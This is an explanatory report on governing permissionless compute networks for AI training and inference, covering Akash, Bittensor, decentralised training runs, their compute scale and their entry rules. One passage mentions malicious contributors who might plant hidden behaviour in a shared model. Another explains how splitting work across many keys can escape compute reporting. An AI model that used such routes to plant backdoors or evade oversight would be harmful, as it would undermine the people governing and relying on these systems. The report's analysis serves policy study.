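# Governing permissionless compute networks for AI, and who can be excluded from them

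## What an open compute network is and who might be kept out of one

An open compute network pools processors that belong to many owners and either rents them out or sets them to a common task. The processors are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. The network's builders claim that nobody needs an operator's approval to take part. With an ordinary cloud service such as Amazon's, one company owns the machines, signs up customers and can close their accounts. An open network replaces that company with software, and participants deal with one another under published rules. The network typically records offers, deposits and payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in identical copies.

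This complicates compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and computing facilities it needs. Compute governance relies on chip sellers and cloud companies complying when a government orders them not to serve someone. On an open network, it is often unclear who could carry out such an order, and the answer varies by network and by role.

### Open to whom, and for what

*Permissionlessness* (Nabben and Zargham, 2022) defines a system as permissionless if people can use it and help develop and govern it by following publicly stated procedures, without an authority's permission. On a permissioned blockchain, by contrast, a central authority chooses in advance which computers check new entries, and it may also limit who can read the ledger or add to it (Seira, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Governance of Permissionless Blockchain Networks*).

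A network is permissionless if anyone who meets its published technical or financial conditions can join without approval, even if those conditions are hard to meet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a language model over the internet without a list of approved contributors. They expected each contributor to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, data-centre chips that very few individuals own.

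A network that anyone can join can still exclude participants later. Nabben and Zargham point out that nodes (a node is one participant's machine, or group of machines) can blacklist a rule-breaker or drop the connection. Email has worked this way for decades. Anyone can send a message, but receiving servers discard much of their incoming mail as spam. Nabben and Zargham think email is arguably a failed case of permissionlessness, partly because nobody has clearly specified the rules of access.

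They also separate using a system from developing it and from governing it. Compute networks need a finer division, because a person can have at least five roles in one: supplying processors, renting them, checking other people's work, starting a training run, or changing the rules. A network may open some of these roles and close others, so whether it is permissionless depends on the role.

Changing the rules is usually the most restricted role. Seira and colleagues write that anyone can generally read the code of Bitcoin or Ethereum and propose improvements, but only a few people can almost always modify it. According to press reports, Bitcoin's main software has five key maintainers. Their power is limited because a change takes effect only when the people who run nodes install it. Those who disagree can fork the network by copying the software and the ledger and continuing under different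 rules. A minority of Ethereum's nodes did so after the majority accepted a change to undo a large theft. Forking is less effective for a compute network because it doesn't copy the processors, so the owners of the machines would also have to join the new network.

### Three kinds of network

Rental markets are the type of open compute network most like a cloud service. Akash matches "tenants", who want to run a program, with "providers", who offer computing capacity. The network io.net runs a similar market. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes both as places where anyone can supply or buy GPU capacity.

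Bittensor pays for scored work instead. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes it as a pool of subnets, each a small market for one product such as translation or file storage. A subnet's creator defines the task for the "miners", who do the work, and how validators query the miners and score their answers. The blockchain records deposits, scores and rewards. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants in each. Of the tokens a subnet receives, 41% go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. These tokens are newly issued, not paid by customers, so a miner can earn even if nobody outside the network wants the result. The owner's role also matters for exclusion, because that one party decides what counts as good work.

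In a collective training run, many contributors work on a single model. The best-known organisers are the startups Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis, and their claims of openness need to be checked for each run. Lidin and colleagues class two earlier efforts, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience, as whitelisted (open only to contributors on an approved list) and their own Covenant-72B as permissionless. They are competitors, but Nous Research's own *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* is consistent with their classification. It said that the company would screen compute providers centrally on its test network and move to a permissionless one over time. Pluralis's setup guide, *Running Agora*, shows a new node downloading the model and then waiting for authorization, which either a person or a program could grant. Hu and Rong call the swarm of machines behind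 INTELLECT-2, a later Prime Intellect model, permissionless.

The kinds can overlap. Covenant-72B was a collective training run, and it ran on one of Bittensor's subnets.

### One job, from request to payment

Someone who wants to rent a GPU on Akash for a day first needs a key, which is a pair of linked numbers. The tenant signs messages with the private number. Anyone can check the signature with the public number, which also serves as the tenant's name on the network. The pair itself doesn't reveal a legal name or a country. The tenant also needs tokens, the digital money used to settle accounts on the network.

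The tenant writes a file that states which program to run, how much processing power and memory it needs, and the most the tenant will pay. Submitting the file to the blockchain with a deposit creates an order. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the order stays open for about five minutes, during which providers bid at or below the tenant's maximum. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*, an older page, says each bid also requires a deposit, which the provider gets back when the bid closes. The tenant picks a bid, which becomes a lease, and sends the provider detailed instructions for running the program.

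The tenant then owes a payment with every new block, the batch of entries added to the ledger. Transferring tokens that often would be slow and insecure, so the tenant's deposit is held in escrow and the software deducts payments from it at the agreed rate. The lease lasts until someone closes it or the escrow runs out.

No central office approved either party, but the provider could have declined to bid, and the tenant could have turned the provider down. Akash Network's *Architectural Overview* describes independent auditors who inspect providers' hardware and publish signed statements about them. Tenants can limit their choice to providers with such statements, but they don't have to.

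Akash pays for time, but a collective training run has to pay for results, so it needs two more roles. A coordinator is the person, server or program that starts the run and decides whose work enters the model. A validator checks the work. In Covenant-72B, each contributor held a complete copy of the model, trained it for 30 steps on assigned data, compressed the resulting changes and uploaded them to online storage. The validator tested some of these updates by applying each to the model and measuring whether the model's errors on small samples of text went down. An update that helped more on random text than on the contributor's assigned text received a negative score, because the contributor had probably copied someone else's work or skipped the assignment. The validator then chose the round's best updates, and every contributor merged them into its own copy. The scores also helped determine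 rewards.

Lidin and colleagues let anyone join their training run, but they merged only some contributors' updates in each round. They deliberately kept slightly more contributors active than they merged updates from, so that a replacement was always ready. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a different division of work, in which the coordinator is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the official state of the training run.

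### Distributed and decentralised training

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue for distinguishing two terms that writers on AI policy often use interchangeably. Distributed training takes place at several distant sites coordinated by one central entity, while decentralised training runs on computers that a community contributes and has no central coordinator. Both use the same methods to let machines exchange results less often or in smaller amounts, but a regulator who wants to stop a distributed run can contact the one company coordinating it.

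Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by the number of parties that contribute compute and the number of places where it stands:

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised, such as xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical; no example | Decentralised, such as INTELLECT-1 |

The grid fits their definitions imperfectly. INTELLECT-1 sits in the decentralised cell because many parties in many places contributed to it, but Lidin and colleagues describe it as a permissioned run. The number of parties and places does not show who decides which parties can join. Kryś and colleagues partly allow for this by distinguishing two ways a run can remain centralised. All machines may synchronise through a single server, or an organisation may assign the tasks and monitor the machines. In practice "decentralised" covers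 a range, and they wrote in mid-2025 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised, though some developers said they aimed to achieve this.

### What compute governance takes for granted

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through hardware. Unlike data, algorithms and trained models, chips are physical objects that can't easily be copied. The paper names four properties that make compute suitable for regulation: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a handful of companies dominate its supply chain. Open networks challenge some of these properties much more than others.

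Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that decentralised training might undermine the detection of AI compute. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and fills a large building, which is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. A machine with eight such chips draws about 10 kilowatts. If training can run on many small installations, there may be no conspicuous building to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further, saying that physical detectability could erode within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It is very uncertain whether that scaling will continue. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest cloud companies to stay ahead of open projects, partly because they can adopt any useful method those projects invent.

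Excludability, the ability to keep someone from using compute, is the property that matters most for open networks, and it can hold for each machine without holding for the network as a whole. Sastry and colleagues reason that anyone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent it from someone who does, and that whoever possesses it can keep others off, by unplugging it if necessary. This is true of every machine on Akash. But while a cloud company's refusal covers all of its chips, an Akash provider's refusal covers only that provider's part of the network, so a tenant refused by ninety-nine providers can still rent from a hundredth that accepts. The network as a whole can exclude someone only if the providers share a blacklist or a service they all need enforces one.

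On an open network, the amount of compute used is harder to attribute to particular users, though not always harder to see. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one training run among several cloud companies so that no piece is large enough to trigger a report. Someone with many keys could do the same on an open network. However, Akash's orders, bids and prices are on a public ledger, so outsiders can learn more about them than about Amazon's contracts. An observer could count the leases but would struggle to tell whether forty leases belong to forty people or to one.

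Open networks change the supply of chips least. Their GPUs come from the same few factories as everyone else's, and Kryś and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips remain relevant, because the new methods change how developers can combine compute but do not reduce how much they need. Some builders of such networks are more hopeful. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) cites the same four properties and presents decentralised training as a direct attack on the bottleneck. It argues that if developers can break training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle, networks of small actors could train capable models. This would add many processors that people already own, which export controls can no longer block. However, Covenant-72B expected each contributor to have eight B200s, which are far more powerful than consumer hardware.

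Hu and Rong draw the most pessimistic conclusion. They argue that partial decentralisation at several layers adds up to a "governance vacuum", in which either nobody can identify a responsible party or the responsible party cannot alter the running system. An order can fail for either reason. But they claim more about existing training networks than the evidence supports. They place Prime Intellect and Nous Research's training software at the "fully decentralized" end of their scale, although Nous Research announced central screening for its test network. Covenant-72B fits their argument better, but even there a validator chose whose work counted.

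### Five classes of people to exclude

Who can be excluded also depends on why someone wants to exclude them. Most of the disputed cases fall into five classes. These classes describe whom a government or a network may want to exclude, not whom it should. An embargo, for instance, also excludes students who have done nothing wrong.

| Class | Why someone objects | What the excluder has to know |
|---|---|---|
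| Sanctioned persons | A government has named them and forbids dealings with them | Legal identity |
| Residents of embargoed countries | A government restricts trade with the whole country | Place of residence |
| Holders of illegally obtained chips | Someone smuggled or stole the hardware | The machine's history |
| Organisers of prohibited training runs | The law forbids the run, or requires a licence that they lack | Purpose and total size of the computation |
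| Participants who cheat | They corrupt the work or claim pay for work they did not do | Whether the work is genuine |

Who would have to refuse a sanctioned person also depends on that person's role. A renter of GPUs receives a service and a supplier receives money, and sanctions law may forbid both. Holders of smuggled chips matter mainly as suppliers, and organisers of prohibited runs mainly as renters or coordinators. One person or firm can fall into several classes, as when a firm in an embargoed country rents out smuggled chips. Prohibited runs are still largely hypothetical. The compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers rather than banning runs.

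Networks are built to catch the first class, cheats. Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, separate malicious participants, who might plant hidden behaviour in a shared model, from free riders, who take the benefits and contribute nothing. A validator can look for both by examining the work, without learning who sent it. The other four classes depend on facts about people, places, hardware and purposes, which a key or a correct result doesn't reveal. Participants also have a reason to pay for detecting cheats, who cost them money. A sanctioned supplier whose GPUs return correct results costs them nothing, so probably nobody will look for one unless the law gives somebody on the network a reason to.

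## How much AI work open networks can do

How much it matters to be excluded from an open network depends on how much work the network can do. The largest model that independent contributors had trained together over the internet by mid-2026 took roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train a leading commercial model of 2025. Open networks are less limited in running or adjusting finished models, because machines doing those jobs exchange much less data.

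### Why training needs fast links

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training software makes the model predict pieces of text, measures the errors, and calculates a gradient, a list showing which way to move each weight to reduce the errors. To train on many chips, developers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. At each step, the software averages the gradients from all the groups and updates every copy in the same way. A gradient is about as large as the model, so the groups have to send that much data at every step.

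Data centres have special cabling to move data between chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the links between chips in one server at hundreds of gigabytes per second and the links between servers at tens. Participants on the internet have hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousand times less than the links between servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, gives a worked example in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) using DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange of gradients would take about eight days. Training took about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take some 5,000 years at that speed.

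Waiting for every copy also makes the run fragile, because one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta could swap in a spare chip and restart from a saved copy. On an open network, the owner of a machine can switch it off and never return.

### Local steps and compressed updates

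Most decentralised runs get around slow links with some version of DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, set out the procedure they used. All *k* nodes begin a round with the same weights, θ. Each trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps and ends with slightly different weights, θ₁ to θₖ. The nodes then average how far they have moved:

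Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

A second calculation, the "outer" step, uses this average to update the old weights, and the next round starts from the updated weights. The nodes communicate once per round instead of once per training step. According to Epoch AI, the inventors ran up to 500 training steps per round with only a small loss of quality.

Training this way is less efficient than ordinary training because the copies of the model drift apart while they work alone, and the loss grows with the number of nodes. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one node to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. Extending that trend to 10,000 nodes suggests a decentralised run would need about six times the compute of a centralised one for the same quality, though nobody has tested this at anything near that scale.

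Developers also shrink what the nodes send. INTELLECT-1 used 100 local steps per round and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, which together cut traffic 400-fold. Covenant-72B used a later method, SparseLoCo. As Lidin and colleagues describe it, the software divides most of an update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits per block instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The node stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. With 30 local steps between exchanges, a contributor uploads about 4,400 times less data than if it sent a full update at every step.

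These savings keep the chips busy most of the time. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for 38 minutes and then typically spent nearly 8 minutes synchronising across three continents, or under 2 minutes when all of them were in the United States. Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger, needed 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of training, so its chips were computing 94.5% of the time. This figure does not account for drift between copies of the model, which reduces how much the model learns from the computation.

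DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both require each contributor to hold the whole model, which is why Covenant-72B needed such expensive machines. Pluralis splits the model instead. In its 2026 run, Avraham and colleagues divided the layers into seven stages, and each node held only one. Nodes pass intermediate results forward through the stages and corrections back. Without compression, a single piece of text would send 671 megabits across every boundary between stages, which would take more than three seconds on a 200-megabit connection. The team designed the model so that these results could be represented exactly with about a hundredth as many numbers. Nodes holding the same stage average 5% of their weights every 20 steps without pausing training.

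Splitting a model across machines gets easier as models grow because, as Epoch AI notes, widening a model increases computation faster than traffic. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* proposes training each block of layers towards its own target, so that error signals don't have to travel through the whole model. The method came close to matching ordinary training on a very small text model, but most of the evidence comes from single machines. In a simulated network, quality fell sharply once fewer than about 60% of updates arrived in time.

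### The runs so far

Volunteers trained models together before the current startups existed. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 run in which volunteers on an approved list took 22 days to do training that would have taken a server with eight V100 chips more than three months. Later runs have been far larger.

The figures below come mainly from the projects' own papers, including *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), though INTELLECT-2's node count comes from Epoch AI. Training compute is given in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Pluralis measured its own total, and the other totals are estimated using the standard figure of six operations per parameter per token (here a fragment of text, not digital money).

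| Run | Size | Participants and hardware | Training FLOP | Quality | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INTELLECT-1**, October–November 2024 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 30 providers; up to 14 nodes at once, each with eight H100s | 6×10²² | About level with Meta's LLaMA-7B of 2023 | Approved contributors |
| **INTELLECT-2**, paper May 2025 | 32 billion parameters; further training of the existing model QwQ-32B | Over 800 nodes; consumer GPUs could take part | Not comparable with training from scratch | Disputed | Open for generating answers; trusted central machines updated the model |
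| **Covenant-72B**, paper March 2026 | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 over the run, 17 per round on average, each with eight B200s or more | 4.8×10²³ | Close to Meta's LLaMA-2-70B of 2023 | Open; a validator chose which updates to merge |
| **Pluralis-8B**, May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 330 outside nodes, about 60 at once, mostly consumer GPUs; also Pluralis's own machines | 3.1×10²² | Slightly behind a centralised reference run | Open to certain GPU models, after checks by a program that Pluralis ran |

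Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that strangers can train a useful model together. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday inference, it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. LLaMA-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as much text, but Covenant's developers had access to newer and better-filtered data than Meta had in 2023. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for such differences. The comparison with a three-year-old model therefore doesn't show that decentralised training is as efficient as centralised training.

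More compute has not always produced a better model. Nous Research's Consilience has 40 billion parameters and had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which implies nearly five times INTELLECT-1's compute. It scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, and its 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, is no better than guessing. Lidin's team competes with Nous Research and tested a version from Consilience's first run, but the gap is large.

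The Pluralis-8B training run provides more evidence about ordinary hardware. Avraham and colleagues report that it processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a centralised cluster of H100s, while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Many contributors left at once around step 40,000, and the model recovered within a few thousand steps. By contrast, INTELLECT-1's developers went back to a saved copy of their model when they lost four of twelve nodes together. Avraham and colleagues judged Pluralis-8B's quality against a centrally trained model with the same compression built in, so their comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines but not any harm from the compression.

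Many of the contributors' machines were also probably servers rather than the home computers that "consumer GPU" suggests. Of the outside nodes, 55% used gaming cards, and the median node had 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a home computer. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, which held 30% of the pooled computing power, and it placed four more machines in each of the five middle stages. If those machines were as powerful as its others, Pluralis supplied slightly over half of the total computing power.

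### The distance from the frontier

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute for a centralised model was about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. That is about 1,040 times the 4.8×10²³ FLOP used to train Covenant-72B, about 8,000 times the compute used for INTELLECT-1, and about 16,000 times that used for Pluralis-8B.

No such estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the current gap. It has probably widened, since Epoch AI found that frontier training compute had recently grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times Covenant-72B's total.

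Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, which was faster than growth at the frontier. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The newest runs have grown more slowly. Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, and its paper appeared some 16 months after INTELLECT-1 finished, which is closer to fivefold a year. At that rate, open networks would keep pace with the frontier but not catch up. This estimate is weak because it rests on only two runs, and one well-funded project could change it.

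Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to stop this growth. Sending only a quarter of the numbers in INTELLECT-1's updates, in 4 bits each instead of 8, would allow a model eight times larger to be trained over the same links. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so the compute would rise about 64-fold. Overlapping communication with training might allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's training compute from 6×10²² to about 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP, although nobody has tested the full combination at that scale.

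It is harder to say how many chips a network could gather. About 15.7 million H100s' worth of AI computing power existed when Epoch AI wrote, and the largest single site held under 2% of it. Most of the rest is busy or belongs to companies with no reason to share it. Epoch AI therefore looked at what earlier networks had managed to attract:

| Precedent | What Epoch AI assumes | Implied training run |
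|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins | Its peak of 2.43×10¹⁸ FLOP per second, sustained for 100 days | 2×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Bitcoin | About $30 billion of equipment, with the same money spent on an AI data centre | 3×10²⁷ FLOP |

The lower figure is similar to the compute behind GPT-4's generation of models, and the higher one would exceed Grok 4. Both comparisons are generous. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are such different workloads that operations counted in one do not translate directly into the other. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, so Bitcoin shows only how much money a network with good rewards can attract. In their paper on INTELLECT-1, Jaghouar and colleagues point out that Bitcoin grew to over 10 gigawatts in 12 years and suggest that pooled AI training could one day exceed any centralised facility.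 But Bitcoin machines have little use besides mining, whereas owners of AI chips can rent them to well-funded companies, which a training network would have to outbid.

Epoch AI concludes that networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, train on 50 to 5,000 times more compute. It says growth could continue at the current rate for three to six years. But at twentyfold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, so networks would reach that limit before they are projected to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade.

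Covenant's starting throughput also seems lower than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI put the throughput of Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9×10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 of a frontier data centre's, but the settings Lidin and colleagues published imply much less. Each contributor processed nearly 12 million tokens per round, which takes about 5×10¹⁸ operations for a model this size. With 17 contributors' work merged in a round of just over 21 minutes, the useful throughput comes to about 7×10¹⁶ FLOP per second, less than 1/4,000 of a frontier data centre's. Folding@home's peak was about 35 times higher than Templar's useful throughput, which fits the lower end of Epoch AI's range for growth.

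### Inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The gap in training compute is a poor guide to how much inference, the running of finished models, a network can do. If a model fits on one machine, that machine only has to receive a question and return an answer, so a thousand machines can serve a thousand users without exchanging anything with each other. A network can also run models it could never have trained, as long as someone has published the weights.

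Slow links matter again when a model is too large for one machine, because its layers are spread over several machines and ordinary software sends data through the whole chain for every new token. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which the machines check several proposed tokens at once, making decentralised inference over 2.5 times faster. *BlockTrain* produces an entire passage in each pass through the chain. Its speed was tested with a 75.8-billion-parameter model on three machines connected over the public internet, but its trained models were far smaller.

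Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more to change its behaviour or add a skill. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, called an adapter. A square matrix with 8,192 rows has 67 million weights. A typical adapter for it might have 262,000, and participants who train together need to exchange only those. Often one participant can do all the fine-tuning alone. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chat model outside the network, using 14.8 billion tokens, just over 1% of the text in the main run. At the pace of the main run, one contributor with eight B200s could have done this in about two and a half weeks. Being able to keep people out of large training runs therefore gives little control over fine-tuning.

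Reinforcement learning falls in between. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful reasoning more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and the machines that do this can work independently. In INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues let outside workers generate attempts on their own hardware while trusted central machines updated the weights and sent out new versions through relay servers. Workers could use a slightly outdated version instead of waiting for the latest one. According to Epoch AI, the outside workers supplied four times as much compute as the central machines.

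It is less clear that training made INTELLECT-2 better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Jaghouar and colleagues report an improvement, but Kryś and colleagues point to a later evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse. They say the cause could be flaws common to this kind of training rather than the decentralised set-up. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on centralised hardware. INTELLECT-2 does show that hundreds of outside machines can supply most of the computing for such a training run, though one company kept the power to change the model.

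### A moving frontier and a fixed level of danger

One view is that the gap leaves governments in control of the AI systems that matter most. If the most capable models always need the largest data centres, a government can supervise them by supervising a few companies. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest cloud companies to keep their lead, partly because they have more money for fast memory and chips. Epoch AI also expects them to stay ahead at the frontier, and adds that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet remaining far behind.

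The opposing view is that danger depends on what a model can do, whether or not a better model exists. Suppose a model becomes able to help an amateur make a biological weapon once it reaches a certain level of skill. Frontier companies reach that level first. Afterwards, better methods reduce the compute needed to reach it again, while open networks grow. The delay is roughly

years = log(gap) ÷ log(network growth per year × efficiency gain per year)

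Some capabilities may first appear at Grok 4's scale, about 1,000 times Covenant-72B's. If open networks grow fivefold a year and better methods cut the necessary compute threefold a year (an assumption for illustration), an open network would reach such a capability in about two and a half years. It would then use about 3×10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above the Folding@home ceiling and above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. If networks did not grow at all, better methods alone would bring the capability within reach in a little over six years. Both dates would stay the same even if the frontier pulled further ahead.

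Both views can be right about different dangers. A lead helps when defenders can use it, for example by finding and fixing software flaws with a stronger model before attackers have a weaker one. Kryś and colleagues say government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised AI stays far enough behind and good defences exist. A lead helps less when defences take longer to build than the lead lasts, or when a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

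How much decentralised training matters also depends on how else people can get a capable model. As long as large companies publish the weights of models better than any a network has trained, someone who wants a dangerous capability can download one and fine-tune it on a few rented machines, so stopping a decentralised training run would deny them very little. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter more if those companies stop publishing their weights.

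## How a machine joins: keys, fees and limited places

A stranger can register a machine on Bittensor, or rent one on Akash, without permission. Several collective training runs have been less open, because the company behind the run chose which contributors to admit, either directly or through a program it controlled. The open networks limit entry mainly by charging for it. This excludes people who can't pay, regardless of their conduct, but someone whom the network's validators rejected one day can pay to enter the next.

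### Registering on Bittensor

A participant joining Bittensor first needs a coldkey, which holds their money, and a hotkey, which signs routine messages. *Mining*, Bittensor's guide for suppliers, defines a miner as a hotkey with a place on a subnet. Bittensor advises miners to create the hotkey on a trusted computer and copy only the hotkey file to the machine that does the work. Anyone with a copy of that file can therefore act as the miner on the network.

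The miner then chooses a subnet and pays its registration fee in TAO, Bittensor's token. There is no application form or enrolment period. Under the default settings, the fee halves every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, and rises 26% each time somebody registers. It can't go below 0.0005 TAO or above 100 TAO. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* puts the token's price at about $345 in March 2026, so the fee could range from about 17 cents to $34,500 at that price. A miner who leaves doesn't get the fee back.

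Three registrations double a subnet's fee (1.26³ ≈ 2), and 72 minutes without a registration halve it, so the fee holds steady at about 60 registrations a day. If it starts at 0.1 TAO, ten registrations in quick succession cost 0.1 × (1.26¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.26 ≈ 3.5 TAO, or about $1,200. Registering the same ten keys 24 minutes apart would take less than four hours and cost about 0.1 TAO each, or about $345 in total, provided nobody else was registering.

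The fee buys one of a limited number of places. A subnet has 256 by default, and its owner can cut that to 64. When a subnet is full, the software removes the lowest-earning participant to make room for each newcomer. Newcomers are safe from removal for 4,096 blocks by default, or about 13.7 hours, though the period is often much longer. If everyone on the subnet is still within that period, the software removes the lowest earner anyway. Only the subnet owner's key is permanently protected.

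These rules let newcomers push out working miners. On a full subnet, the buyer of ten keys in the example above could displace ten established miners without doing any work, because only the new keys would have protection.

After registering, the miner publishes the internet address at which validators can reach its machine. A miner can publish an address without running a server, so an address on the blockchain doesn't prove that a machine exists. Validators test the machine by sending work to that address and scoring the answers. The first earnings may take a while to arrive, because validators refresh their lists of miners only periodically and the software credits earnings about every 72 minutes. Even then, a newcomer earns less than an established miner doing identical work, because the reward formula also counts a miner's record with its validators.

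A subnet's owner can also let people in without a fee. Bittensor's *Running a subnet* describes a proof-of-work option, off by default, in which a newcomer's computer solves a puzzle instead. The owner can offer the fee, the puzzle or both, but must leave at least one available, according to Bittensor's *registration_allowed* page.

This guarantees that strangers can register, but not that they can earn. Owners set the limits of the fee and write the rules for scoring work. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* describes a GPU rental subnet whose validators give a miner a score of zero unless it has locked a deposit for every machine. Validators could use the same method to pay only keys on an approved list. Anyone else could still register, but would earn nothing and eventually lose their place.

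Validators and subnet owners face higher entry costs. According to Bittensor's *Validating*, validators register like miners but then need stake worth about 1,000 TAO. This stake can come from their own tokens or from supporters who delegate theirs. By default, validators must also rank among the top 128 participants by stake, although Learn Bittensor's guide *Mining in Bittensor* gives a maximum of 64 validators.

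Opening a subnet costs at least 1,000 TAO by default. The price doubles each time somebody opens one, then falls back over about two weeks. The network accepts only about one new subnet a day and has room for 128. When all the places are full, a new subnet replaces the one whose token has the lowest average price, a rule that took effect in September 2025, according to Learn Bittensor's *Subnet Deregistration*. New subnets are protected for six months, and if every subnet is still protected, the registration fails.

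Someone who only wants to use a subnet's services doesn't need a place on it, but must go through a validator, because outside applications can't query miners directly. Validators sell this access and can choose their customers. Bittensor is therefore more open to suppliers than to buyers, although a buyer refused by one validator can try another.

### Who admits people on the other networks

Akash's entry procedure is simpler because each rental is a separate deal, in which both sides put down deposits and either can refuse the other. Hu and Rong group io.net with Akash, but they describe it too briefly to establish what deposits, hardware tests or accounts io.net requires.

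The training startups' entry rules vary more. Prime Intellect used an approved list for INTELLECT-1, while Pluralis checks each machine automatically. Psyche, the Nous Research system behind the Consilience run, lets machines join between stretches of training called epochs. According to Galaxy Research, which studies the cryptocurrency industry, at the start of each epoch the coordinator sets the model, the data and the number of machines needed. Newcomers download the latest version of the model during a short warm-up before starting work. This procedure doesn't require an approved list, although Nous Research planned central screening for its test network.

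Another startup, Gensyn, argues in its essay *GPT@home* for training models on the world's home computers and gaming graphics cards. The essay doesn't set out a procedure for joining, so it can't establish how open Gensyn's own network is.

The table compares entry conditions by role. "Unclear" means that the sources discussed here don't settle the point.

| Role | Entrant | Money | Hardware | Who can refuse |
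|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Bittensor miner | Fee, or a puzzle if the owner allows it; a deposit on some subnets | Depends on the subnet | Nobody at registration; validators can withhold scores |
| Supplier | Akash provider | Deposit with each bid | Optional audit | Individual tenants |
| Supplier | io.net provider | Unclear | Unclear | Nobody, according to Hu and Rong |
| Supplier | Covenant-72B contributor | Bittensor's registration fee | Eight B200s or more expected | Nobody at entry; a validator chose which updates to merge |
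| Supplier | INTELLECT-1 contributor | Unclear | Eight H100s per node | Prime Intellect, through an approved list |
| Supplier | INTELLECT-2 worker | Unclear | Consumer GPUs accepted | Nobody, according to Hu and Rong |
| Supplier | Psyche test-network contributor | Unclear | Unclear | Nous Research |
| Supplier | Pluralis-8B contributor | Unclear | Certain GPU models | Pluralis, through a program |
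| Buyer | Akash tenant | Deposit for the lease | None | Individual providers |
| Buyer | io.net customer | Unclear | None | Nobody, according to Hu and Rong |
| Buyer | User of a Bittensor subnet | Whatever a validator charges | None | Individual validators |
| Organiser | Creator of a Bittensor subnet | At least 1,000 TAO | None at registration | Nobody, but registration can fail if no place is free |

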